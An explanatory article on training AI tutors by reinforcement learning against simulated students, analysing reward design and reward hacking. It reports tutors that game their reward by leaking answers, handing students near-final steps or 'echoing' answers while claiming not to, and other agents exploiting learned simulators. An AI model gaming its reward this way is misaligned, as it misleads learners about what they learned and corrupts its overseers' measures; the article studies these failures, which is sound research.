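# AI tutors that exploit simulated students instead of teaching

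## How is a tutor trained on a simulated student?

An AI tutor is a language model that works through problems with a learner in conversation. It asks questions, gives hints and corrects mistakes to help the learner solve similar problems alone later. Ordinary chat models make poor tutors because they were rewarded in training for giving answers, which a tutor has to withhold. Since about 2025, several research groups have tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many courses of action, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. The learner in these training runs is usually a second language model, called a simulated student, and the score often comes from a test the simulated student takes after the conversation.

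A tutor trained on a language model that simulates a student may learn to raise the model's test score in ways that would not help a human learn. This kind of training is still uncommon. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) coded 88 studies of language-model tutoring and found that 14 used a simulated student and 15 optimised the tutor by training.

### Why not use real students?

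Tutors are trained on simulated students mostly because no school could supply as many lessons as quickly or as cheaply. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on roughly 2,000 mathematics problems, with eight conversations about each problem and eight test answers after each conversation, or about 16,000 lessons and 128,000 test answers in total. The run took about 48 hours on four graphics processors and cost around $400.

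Records of real learners accumulate more slowly than simulated ones. In one corpus of English essays that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used for *StudentSim*, the median learner had written three essays. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) write that they could not get access to students at the scale they needed, and they call the lack of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

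A simulated student can also be reset to the same starting point as often as the experimenter likes. A child who has sat through a lesson on fractions cannot be returned to the state they were in before it, so nobody can try a second version of the lesson on the same child in the same state. The training method described below depends on being able to reset the student.

Simulated students are convenient, but researchers have often used them without validating them. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) cites an earlier review of work on simulated learners from 2010 to 2019, before language models became dominant in the field. Almost half of the studies in that review did not formally validate the simulation.

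### The training loop

The design of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the first multi-turn tutor trained this way, shows the steps.

1. The program draws a problem. Each has a single numerical answer, and the student model had solved it in between 1% and 60% of 64 earlier attempts, so there is something left to teach.
2. The student model tries the problem alone, several times over. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model may get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The share of attempts that come out right is the solve rate.
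3. Tutor and student talk, for at most 16 turns. In half of the cases the student opens with an attempt, in the other half the tutor speaks first. The tutor can end the conversation early.
4. The student model reads the conversation and writes out a full solution. It does so eight times, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. This is the post-test.
5. The post-test solve rate, less a penalty if judge models object to how the tutor behaved, becomes the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the tutor's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. The student's weights stay as they were.

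The algorithm adjusts the tutor policy, which is the model's rule for choosing what to say next, given the dialogue so far. The reward is one number for the whole dialogue, with no separate scores for individual turns.

Some projects drop the post-test. In *PEARL* (2026), a judge model reads the finished dialogue and scores it on several teaching criteria, so the reward depends on how the teaching looks to the judge. A post-test has a right answer that a program can check, but the check covers only the final answer, not how the student model arrived at it.

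### From solve rate to gain

A post-test score alone mixes up good teaching with easy problems. Researchers therefore compare it with the solve rate before the dialogue, and the improvement is the simulated gain. The plain version is a subtraction. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, use a normalised version as their reward:

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

Suppose the student model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and in 10 of 16 after it. The solve rate has risen from 0.25 to 0.625, a plain gain of 0.375. The largest possible gain was 0.75, so the normalised gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, which means the dialogue closed half the distance to a perfect score.

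The formula for normalised gain comes from physics teaching. *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) compared test results from 6,542 students in 62 introductory mechanics courses with very different starting levels. Plain gains were smaller in classes that already knew more (a correlation of −0.49 with the pre-test score), while normalised gains hardly depended on the starting level (+0.02). The average normalised gain was 0.23 in traditional lecture courses and 0.48 in courses with a lot of student activity. These students took the test from memory alone, so a tutor that produces a gain of 0.48 in a simulated student has not achieved the same thing.

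Hake applied the formula to class averages, which smooth out much of the luck, whereas a tutor's reward applies it to one dialogue at a time. With 16 attempts, one extra correct answer raises the normalised gain by about 0.07 if the starting solve rate was 1 in 16, and by 0.25 if it was 12 in 16. Macina and colleagues discard test problems with a starting solve rate above 0.75, which removes the problems where one answer would change the gain most. If the student does worse after the dialogue than before, Macina and colleagues simply subtract the starting solve rate from the final one. Without that rule, a drop from 0.75 to zero would count as −3.

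### How the score changes the tutor

Most of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, introduced the method. The tutor holds several dialogues about the same problem, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

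If four dialogues on one problem earn rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.5. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.31. This gives values, called advantages, of roughly −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tutor's words in the fourth dialogue and lowers the probability of its words in the first two. It leaves the student's words out of the calculation because the tutor did not choose them.

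*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an advantage is entirely relative to the other attempts at the same prompt. If all the dialogues on a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the tutor learns nothing from that problem, however good or bad the dialogues were. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also give every tutor turn in a dialogue the same advantage, so a pointless remark in a high-scoring dialogue is reinforced along with the remark that raised the score. Over thousands of dialogues such accidents should average out, leaving the behavior that tends to accompany high scores.

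The normalised gain makes little difference to plain GRPO. All the dialogues in a group share one pre-test score, so as long as the student improves in each of them, the formula shifts and scales their rewards by the same amounts. GRPO cancels both changes when it compares rewards within the group. Normalising matters when the reward also has parts on a fixed scale. Macina and colleagues, for instance, give a flat −0.2 to any dialogue that fails their judges' checks. They train with groups of 16 dialogues and a GRPO variant that they found more stable over long conversations.

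GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* gave this penalty a weight of 0.04. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues set it to 0.001 and Macina and colleagues turned it off, so the reward almost entirely determines how their tutors talk.

### Four kinds of simulated student

The simplest way to simulate a student is to prompt a capable model to play one, perhaps with a persona or a particular misconception. The model then writes each student turn from that prompt and the dialogue so far. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) formalizes this procedure and adds that further training can improve the simulation. However, the model can often produce the right answer itself, so it has to imitate a student who can't, and it may do this poorly. For example, when Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a chess player's recent history and asked for that player's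 next move, it predicted the move correctly 23% of the time.

A second approach is to use a weaker model that makes mistakes without being told to. Macina and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with no persona or scripted misconceptions. Its average solve rate on their problems is a little under 0.3, so its mistakes are real. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use the same model but also tell it to act as much like a student as possible, which puts their student somewhere between the two approaches. The model's mistakes still differ from a human student's. Macina and colleagues concede that such a model lacks a person's working memory, feelings and developmental misconceptions.

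To make simulated students more like real ones, some researchers fine-tune a model, or train it further, on records of what real students wrote or did. *Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026) uses programming students' successive attempts at an exercise. Yang and colleagues first train a small model on the pooled records of many learners and then specialise a copy for each individual. Their chess simulators predict the player's actual move 51% of the time. They use the pooled model to train the tutor. The tutor comments on a real player's bad move, the simulator picks a new move, and the reward is based on a chess engine's rating of the improvement.

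The mistakes in these records come from people, but the reactions to tutoring do not entirely. The training examples pair a tutor's guidance with the correct answer it was meant to lead to, whether or not the real student reached that answer. The simulator therefore learns how to respond to help from these correct answers. For chess and mathematics, a language model also wrote the guidance.

The oldest kind of simulated student is a knowledge-tracing formula, which estimates whether a learner has mastered a skill from their record of right and wrong answers. Bayesian knowledge tracing, the classic version, uses four probabilities: that the learner had the skill at the start, that one round of practice teaches it, that a learner without the skill guesses right, and that a learner with it slips and answers wrong. If the estimated probability of mastery is 0.4, the guess rate is 0.2 and the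 slip rate is 0.1, the predicted chance of a correct answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. A correct answer then raises the mastery estimate to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, before accounting for any learning from the practice itself.

Such formulas can serve as a training environment. In *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (2025), the program being trained chooses the next exercise and is rewarded for the rise in estimated knowledge. *Exploiting Cognitive Structure for Adaptive Learning* (2019) built two simulated learners of this type, one from hand-written rules and one from real records, and measured their knowledge at the start and end of each session. But the classic formula doesn't take what a tutor says as input, so a clear explanation and a useless one have the same effect on its estimate. This makes it suitable for training a tutor to order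 exercises, but not to hold a conversation.

Scarlatos and colleagues use a language model for knowledge tracing, which here means predicting from the conversation how likely the student's next reply is to be correct. They combine that probability with a rating of teaching quality, and train the tutor to prefer the better-scoring of two possible remarks. The predictor is fairly accurate on a standard set of tutoring dialogues (0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). GPT-3.5 played the students in those dialogues, so the figure measures how well the predictor anticipates GPT-3.5's replies, not those of real students.

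### What a frozen student can learn

In the training loops described above, the student is frozen, meaning its weights never change, so it learns nothing lasting. Only its context, the text it reads before answering, can alter its answers. The context holds the problem at the pre-test, and a problem plus some or all of the conversation at the post-test. Macina and colleagues accordingly define the student's knowledge as whatever the dialogue so far enables it to do.

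The simulated student stays the same from the first dialogue to the last, which helps the experimenter because a rising score reflects a change in the tutor. The tutor also cannot lower the student's pre-test score to make its contribution look larger, at least when the pre-test ends before any dialogue begins, as in Macina and colleagues' set-up.

Using a frozen student also changes what "gain" means. A person's gain between two tests is evidence that the person has changed, whereas a frozen student's gain measures the effect of a piece of text on a fixed program. The text may contain an explanation that the program can follow. It may also contain the answer, a phrase that triggers a calculation the program could already do, or the student's own earlier working, which gives it a second try at the problem. Any of these can raise the solve rate, and the reward for a given rise is the same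 whatever caused it. What a gain shows therefore depends largely on which text the designers let the student see. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues leave the whole conversation in view, while Macina and colleagues hide the tutor's words and set a new problem.

The simulated student also keeps nothing after the session. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that the proper measure of learning is a delayed test of whether the learner can still apply the material. A student model whose weights are frozen can't meaningfully take such a test. A week later, it would do just as well as on the day if the transcript were in its context, and would return to its pre-test solve rate otherwise.

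## When is a higher score exploitation and not teaching?

The designers of these training runs want learning but cannot measure it during training, so the reward is a proxy that a program can compute. Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the literal terms of a task without doing what its designers intended. In reinforcement learning, it is usually called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a program in a boat-racing game that spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

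They also gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable if one ranks some policy A above another policy B and the other ranks B above A. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though cleaning the kitchen still earns nothing.

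This definition is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including random mixtures of actions, two rewards can avoid all reversals only if they rank the policies identically or one of them is constant. Almost any proxy is therefore hackable, so calling a tutor's reward hackable tells us little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on a proxy correlated with the true reward earns less true reward than some reference policy. For a tutor, the natural reference is the model before training. But a tutor could get half of its score gain from tricks and still teach better than it did before training, so this definition would miss much of what matters here.

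### When the environment is a learned model

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, separates programs that exploit a badly chosen objective from programs that pursue a sound objective through a fault in the environment. In one case, researchers rewarded a program for winning small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The program learned to run its units out of the area it controlled, at which point the game's own computer player took over and fought competently. Because the rewards rose, training seemed to be going well. A tutor can similarly collect its reward when its simulated student would have solved the problem anyway.

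A simulated student is a learned model, so its faults are harder to list than those of the game, whose rules were written by people. The best-known early case of a program exploiting a learned model is in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, where the player has to dodge fireballs. They trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what would happen next, then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's version of the game. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that worked there but don't work in the real game. Some movements kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some episodes, and others extinguished fireballs as they began to form.

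The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber varied how much randomness the learned game contained. With very little randomness, their controller averaged 2,086 steps in the learned game and 193 in the real one, slightly worse than random play (210). With much more, it averaged 918 steps in the learned game and 1,092 in the real one. Of the five settings they tried, the one with the best simulated score had the worst real score.

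These results come from two different faults. The fireball trick depended on what the controller did. At the lowest randomness setting, however, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, so it got a near-perfect score without having to learn anything. Similarly, simulated students may respond too well to some peculiar wording, or they may improve regardless of what the tutor writes.

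The comparison with tutoring is limited because Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could read the internal state of the network that simulated the game, whereas a tutor sees only the student's words. Exploits should therefore be harder for a tutor to find, but it still gets a reward whenever it finds one by chance.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, extend the definition of Skalse and colleagues to learned environments. A learned environment is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. They prove that, for any sufficiently rich set of policies, every learned environment is exploitable unless it reproduces the true ranking exactly or all policies score the same. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this. The proof covers only environments with finitely many states and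 actions, but it makes asking how much a simulator can be exploited more useful than asking whether it can be.

### How large can the error be?

For a given tutor policy, the error is

error = simulated gain − real gain

where the real gain is what a real learner at the same starting level would make with the same tutor on the same test. A positive error means that the simulator overrates the tutor. If the error were the same for every policy, it would do no harm in training, because GRPO compares dialogues only with each other. The harm comes from errors that favour some ways of tutoring over others.

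One can bound the error by measuring how closely the simulated student's replies match a learner's. The standard measure is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a simulated student accepts a correction with probability 0.80 and a learner does so with probability 0.75, and both otherwise reject it, the distance is 0.05. Random draws from two distributions can always be paired so that they differ with probability equal to this distance, a textbook fact that *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) also relies on. Suppose the distance is at most e at each of the student's T turns, the last of which is the test answer.

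1. Start two copies of the same lesson, one with the simulated student and one with the learner.
2. As long as the two conversations are identical, the tutor faces the same situation in both and can write the same words. The next student replies then differ with probability at most e.
3. Over T student turns, the probability that the conversations part at some point is at most e added up T times, or T × e.
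4. If they never part, the test scores are equal. If they do, the scores differ by at most 1, because a solve rate lies between 0 and 1. The expected scores therefore differ by at most T × e.

If both students have the same pre-test score, this also bounds the error in the gain. With ten replies and one test answer, T is 11, so the bound is 0.55 when e = 0.05.

The argument is a simple case of the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tightens the general version by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap. Here, each turn preserves at least 95% of the probability that the conversations still match, so the bound falls from 0.55 to 1 − 0.95^11, or about 0.43. Even with this bound, a simulated gain of 0.375, as in the previous section's example, could correspond to a real gain of zero. We could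 be certain that one tutor is better than another only if their simulated scores differed by more than twice the bound, or 0.86. For the simple bound to fall to 0.05, e would have to be about 0.0045, or roughly one deviating reply in 220.

Even e = 0.05 is optimistic, because a child and a language model rarely write the same sentence, so the distance between their exact texts is close to 1. Grouping replies by meaning (a correct step, a particular mistake, a request for help) gives a smaller e, but the bound then holds only if the wording within a group has no effect on the rest of the lesson. The bound is also for the worst case. The true error may well be small, since errors at different turns can cancel and many differences in wording don't affect the test answer, but closely matching replies are not enough to show that it is.

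### Why training makes the error worse

A researcher who wanted to estimate e would probably compare simulated and real replies in ordinary tutoring dialogues, but training moves the tutor away from those dialogues. A heavily trained tutor might produce strange turns unlike anything in the tutoring records used to fine-tune the student model, so the model's replies to them would be extrapolations. Ha and Schmidhuber similarly say their controller failed because it reached situations that were rare in the recordings, where the learned game was wrong. If e were 0.02 in ordinary dialogues and 0.10 in the new ones, the tighter bound for 11 turns would rise from 0.20 to 0.69.

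Training also pushes this drift toward whatever scored well, and a dialogue can score well because the teaching was good or because the simulator inflated the score. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) therefore treats the policy as an adversary that searches for the learned simulator's biggest error. GRPO's drift penalty would slow this search, but the tutors in the previous section were trained with little or no penalty.

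A customer service experiment shows what exploitation can look like when a language model plays the simulated person. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to handle requests such as bookings and returns, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. A program judged success by checking the final state of a database, so the reward did not depend on a judge model. One version of the agent trained with a customer whose replies were nearly deterministic, and another trained with a more varied customer. The first version earned higher rewards and earned them sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the first version's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply, while its score with the original customer stayed high. With GPT-4.1, the version trained with the varied customer held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the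 first.

This is good evidence that an agent can over-specialise to one simulator without any sign of this in its training score. Zeng and colleagues think the agent had learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, which is plausible, but they infer it from the score curves. The comparison was also between two language models, so it doesn't show how either version would have done with human customers.

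Some overrating would occur even if training never exploited the simulator's weak points, because developers keep the policy that scores best. Suppose 100 tutor policies are equally good with people, and the simulator's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the top-scoring policy would be overrated by about 0.125. With 10 policies the figure would be about 0.08, and with 1,000 about 0.16.

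If the policies also differ in true quality, again with a standard deviation of 0.05, the top scorer of the 100 will be about 0.18 above the average in the simulator, and about half of that advantage will be real. A selected tutor can therefore be both better than its rivals and overrated. Running it again on fresh dialogues with the same student model won't correct the overrating, because the error comes from the simulator and not from sampling, but testing it with a different student might.

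Successive versions of a tutor in training resemble each other and share many of their errors, so the effect is weaker than it would be with 100 independent policies. But training also builds on each error that raised the score, so it can reach errors much larger than any in a random sample.

### Three explanations for bad behaviour in a trained tutor

When a trained tutor scores well and also does something no good teacher would do, the tutor may do it because the simulator rewards that behavior. There are other possible explanations, and they call for different fixes.

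| Explanation | Simulated score if the tutor stops doing it | Real pupils' scores on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator artifact | Falls | Gain little or nothing from it |
| Flaw that real pupils share | Falls | Rise too, without the learning they seem to show |
| Reward-neutral behaviour | Stays the same | Could go either way |

A tutor exploits the simulator in the strict sense when it raises its score through a simulator artifact, which is a feature of the student model that real learners lack. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), a paper on training dialogue systems, gives the example of simulated users who agree with the system's mistakes. In tutoring, if a simulated student accepted whatever the tutor said, the tutor could score as well by stating an answer as by explaining it. The way to fix such artifacts is to improve the student model.

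Leaked test items are a different problem. If the tutor works through a question that will appear on the test, a real pupil will also do well on it, perhaps without being able to solve similar questions. The simulated and real gains rise together, so the error defined above can be zero while both gains overstate what the pupil has learned. The test has to change, because a more realistic simulated student would not fix this.

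Reward-neutral behaviour neither raises nor lowers the score, so training does not remove it. For example, a tutor may praise every answer, right or wrong, because the chat model it started from did. A handover that leaves the reward unchanged is another example. Such habits can still be bad for people, and a penalty or an instruction can remove them without lowering the reward. Recognising them requires checking how often the tutor behaved this way before training and whether the score drops when the behaviour stops, because a transcript of the trained tutor shows neither.

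### Reward hacking with a rule-based learner

In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) trained tutors in a simulated Python course and observed reward hacking. Their simulated learner is a set of rules with a mastery value for each of 27 concepts. At each step the tutor picks one of eight actions, such as giving a hint, setting an exercise or encouraging the learner, and the rules update the learner's mastery and engagement. By design, encouragement raises engagement more than any other action (by up to 0.8) and adds nothing to mastery.

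The experiment compared four set-ups. One tutor was rewarded only for engagement and another only for mastery. A third had a mixed reward, weighted 0.3 on engagement, 0.5 on mastery and 0.2 on choosing appropriate actions. The fourth had the same mixed reward but was also forced to respect the order of prerequisites and keep the average difficulty of its actions above a minimum. Each set-up ran for 30 sessions of 150 steps, spread over struggling, average and advanced learners, for a total of 18,000 steps across the four set-ups.

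| Reward | Share of steps spent on encouragement | Mastery gain (struggling / average / advanced) | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.011 / 0.013 / 0.013 | 0.645 |
| Mixed | 32.6% | 0.010 / 0.012 / 0.016 | 0.317 |
| Mastery only | 1.9% | 0.014 / 0.018 / 0.021 | 0.105 |
| Mixed, with enforced rules | 12.2% | 0.013 / 0.017 / 0.022 | 0.102 |

Surprisingly, the tutor with the mixed reward encouraged learners even more often than the one rewarded for engagement alone. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement was a safe choice whenever the gain in mastery from other actions was small or uncertain. The reward's scaling fits this explanation. They multiplied engagement by 3 and mastery by 100, then applied weights of 0.3 and 0.5. One encouragement could therefore add 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72, while a typical mastery step of 0.01 added only 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, even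 though mastery had the larger weight.

The severity index multiplies a tutor's reward, as a share of the highest reward in any set-up, by a combined rate of breaking three rules about progress, difficulty and the balance between engagement and mastery. Olukola and Rahimi conclude from it that enforced rules work better than adjusting the reward. The index is weak evidence for this because the fourth tutor was forced to meet a minimum difficulty, which is also one of the rules the index scores. That tutor did about as well on mastery as the one rewarded only for mastery. Its differences in mastery from the engagement-only tutor were in the expected direction but were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The enforced minimum did prevent one kind of failure. Without it, some tutors repeated a single action for most of the session, in one case encouraging the learner in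 133 of 150 steps.

In the scheme above, this is a flaw that real pupils share. The simulated learner followed its rules, and the problem came from rewarding engagement. A tutor that kept real pupils happy without teaching them would earn the same reward. The experiment also gives little evidence of how common the problem is, since Olukola and Rahimi built in an action with high engagement and no learning. They call it a worst-case simplification and note that encouragement can help real learners persist.

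A language-model student allows exploits that this rule-based learner does not, because the rule-based learner reads no text and a tutor can't raise its score through wording. The rule-based learner is also easier to check, since its mastery values are stored separately from the reward and Olukola and Rahimi could compare the two directly. A frozen language model has no separate record of mastery, and the post-test used as the tutor's reward is usually also the evidence that the student has learned something.

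## How can a tutor put the answer into the student's context?

The simplest way for a tutor to raise the post-test score is to get the answer into the conversation. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' set-up, the post-test repeats the tutored problem while the student model can still read the whole conversation. The student can therefore copy any answer that appears there and write a plausible solution around it. Only the final number counts, so a copied answer scores as well as one the student reasoned out.

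The student is more likely to copy because its instructions state that a test is coming, that the teacher has more experience in mathematics, and that it is best to collaborate. Real pupils could also copy if they had a transcript of the lesson during a test on the same question, so this is mostly a flaw they share rather than an artifact of the simulator.

### Ways of giving the answer away

In a constructed problem, a tank is three-fifths full, and drawing off 18 litres leaves it three-tenths full. How much does the tank hold? The 18 litres are three-tenths of the tank, so it holds 60 litres.

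The tutor can simply tell the student the answer, "60 litres". In one dialogue from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, a tutor trained without any penalty for giving away answers is helping with an equation that has five solutions. It works through every case in its first message and ends with the boxed answer, before the student has written anything.

A tutor can also do everything except the last step and then ask, "18 litres is three-tenths of the tank, so what is 18 ÷ 3 × 10?" The student does some arithmetic but none of the reasoning that made the problem hard, and the answer it writes is in the context when the post-test begins. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also saw this shortcut, and give "2+3=?" as an example.

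A third way is for the tutor to work through a nearly identical problem, such as one about a barrel instead of the tank. This gives away the answer if the numbers are the same, and even if they differ, the student can follow the solution line by line. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) lists renumbered practice problems among the ways learners can get solutions out of a tutor that is supposed to withhold them. That a tutor would find this trick during training is an inference. The trick would be hard to forbid because working through a different example is also a normal way to teach, and the rules that Macina and colleagues give their judge explicitly allow it.

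Finally, the tutor can state the result and have the student repeat it. Macina and colleagues saw this while developing their tutor and call it "answer-echo laundering", though they don't say how often it happened. A dialogue that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as an example of good guidance contains a clear case. In the problem, someone has pressed the square-root key instead of the square key and got 9, and the student must find what the square key would have given. The tutor gets the student to work out that 9² is 81. It then announces that the correct answer would have been 81, adds that it is not giving the answer away, and asks for the answer. The student says 81, and the tutor praises it for working this out alone.

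The correct answer is 6,561, because 81 is the number that was typed in. A student that repeated 81 in the post-test would score zero, so copying helps only when the tutor is right.

### A penalty for telling

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues expected tutors to give answers away, so they added a penalty for doing so to the reward. Their tutor, which later work calls TutorRL, starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and is instructed not to reveal the answer. They used 10,000 problems from BigMath, a large mathematics dataset, for training and 500 for testing. The student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solves about 25% of the problems unaided, while the untrained tutor model solves about 66%.

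The reward for a dialogue is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

Here r_sol is the post-test solve rate, between 0 and 1. A second language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judges each dialogue four times. Two of the judgments use a prompt about leaked answers, and two use a prompt about style, which rejects long messages and tutors who dominate the conversation. The term r_ped is 1 if the dialogue passes all four times and 0 otherwise. A rejected dialogue loses λ (lambda), the penalty weight.

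Suppose the student solves the tank problem in 2 of 8 attempts before the lesson, and the tutor produces four dialogues. (The real reward also includes small bonuses and deductions for format, which don't matter here.)

| What the tutor does | Post-test | Judges | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the tank holds 60 litres | 8 of 8 | Reject | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Asks only for 18 ÷ 3 × 10 | 7 of 8 | Reject | 0.875 | −0.125 |
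| Asks what share of the tank the 18 litres were | 5 of 8 | Accept | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Offers encouragement only | 2 of 8 | Accept | 0.250 | 0.250 |

At λ = 0, the dialogue that states the answer gets the highest reward. The average reward is 0.69, and the dialogue with the useful question falls slightly below it, with an advantage of −0.2. GRPO would therefore make that question less likely, although it more than doubled the student's solve rate. At λ = 1, the dialogue with the question gets the highest reward, with an advantage of +1.5.

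This depends on the judges rejecting the second dialogue. If they accept it, it keeps its score of 0.875 and has the highest advantage in the group even at λ = 1, at +1.3 compared with +0.6 for the useful question. It scores 0.25 more on the post-test than the useful question, so it is the worse choice only if its expected penalty exceeds 0.25. The judges would have to reject it more than a quarter of the time at λ = 1, and more than half the time at λ = 0.5.

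The penalty also fails to discourage giving the answer in two cases. A dialogue loses λ only once, so a tutor that has already talked too long loses nothing more by giving the answer. And if the judges reject every dialogue in a group, GRPO cancels the penalty because it is the same for all of them, and the dialogue with the highest solve rate still ranks first. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version in which every rejected dialogue gets a flat −λ whatever its solve rate. This fixes both problems, but the tutor then learns nothing from a group in which every dialogue is rejected.

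### What happened to the trained tutors

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on the 500 held-out problems. To avoid reusing the judge from training, they had Gemma3-27B, a model from another family, decide whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
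| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judges' verdict only, no solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled both the gain in the student's solve rate and the share of dialogues in which the tutor leaked the answer. Before training, the tutor leaked it in 29.3% of dialogues despite instructions not to, so most of the leaking came from training. The size of the gain is also consistent with the student copying the tutor's answer. If the student always did so, its solve rate would rise by about 41 points, from about 25% to about 66%, and the observed rise was 36.2 points. This is only a rough check, because training may have changed how well the tutor solves problems.

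The penalised tutors did better than the untrained one on both measures. At λ = 1.5, the gain in solve rate was nearly twice the untrained tutor's, and the leak rate was less than a fifth of the untrained tutor's. Leaks can't explain most of that 21.2-point gain. They occurred in 5.4% of dialogues, and each dialogue can raise its own solve rate by at most 100 points, so they can add at most 5.4 points to the average. At least 15.8 points came from dialogues that the test judge considered free of leaks.

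What the tutor did in those dialogues is less clear. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, leaks fell by 64 points while the gain fell by only 5. Full answers may have added little, because a good hint helps this student almost as much. The tutor may instead have moved to hints that solve nearly all of the problem but that the judge doesn't count as leaks. The student may also have corrected itself after being told that something was wrong, whatever the hint said. Any mixture of the three would fit the table.

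Some independent evidence suggests that the penalty improved the tutoring itself. On MathTutorBench, a separate benchmark, a scoring model that played no part in training compared the tutors' replies with those of human teachers. In the test of how well a reply supports the student's own work, it rated the untrained model's reply above the teacher's 37% of the time, the λ = 0 tutor's 39% and the λ = 1.25 tutor's 57%. These are still a model's ratings of replies, and they don't measure learning.

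The effect of λ is also uneven. The tutor trained at λ = 1.0 leaked more than the one at λ = 0.75 and did worse on both measures than the one at λ = 1.25. With 500 test problems, the gap between 10.6% and 18.4% is too large to come from the choice of problems, so the training runs probably differed by chance. The table is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for any particular value of λ.

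Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues warn that a model may find shortcuts if the reward is underspecified or the penalty badly chosen, and they urge safeguards and proper user testing before anyone deploys such a tutor with students. They trained against a single student model, which may not reflect the diversity of real learners, and only on mathematics. They did not test with real students, so it is unknown from this work whether the tutor at λ = 1.5 would teach a pupil more than the one at λ = 0. That seems likely, but it is an inference from what teachers know about handing out answers.

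### Why the penalty is only a partial fix

A penalty works only on leaks the judge detects. The leak prompt instructs the judge to reject a tutor that gives the full answer upfront, reveals all the key steps in one message, or walks through the whole solution without engaging the student. A tutor that reveals one step per message and asks a small question after each could pass. The calculator dialogue above could also pass, because the student is busy throughout.

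Judges can do well when the question is narrow. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, asked their judge only whether a tutor's turn revealed the final answer. After they refined the prompt over several rounds, the judge agreed with human annotators at an average kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They checked this on just 30 examples. Partial leaks are harder to judge because people don't agree on what counts as one.

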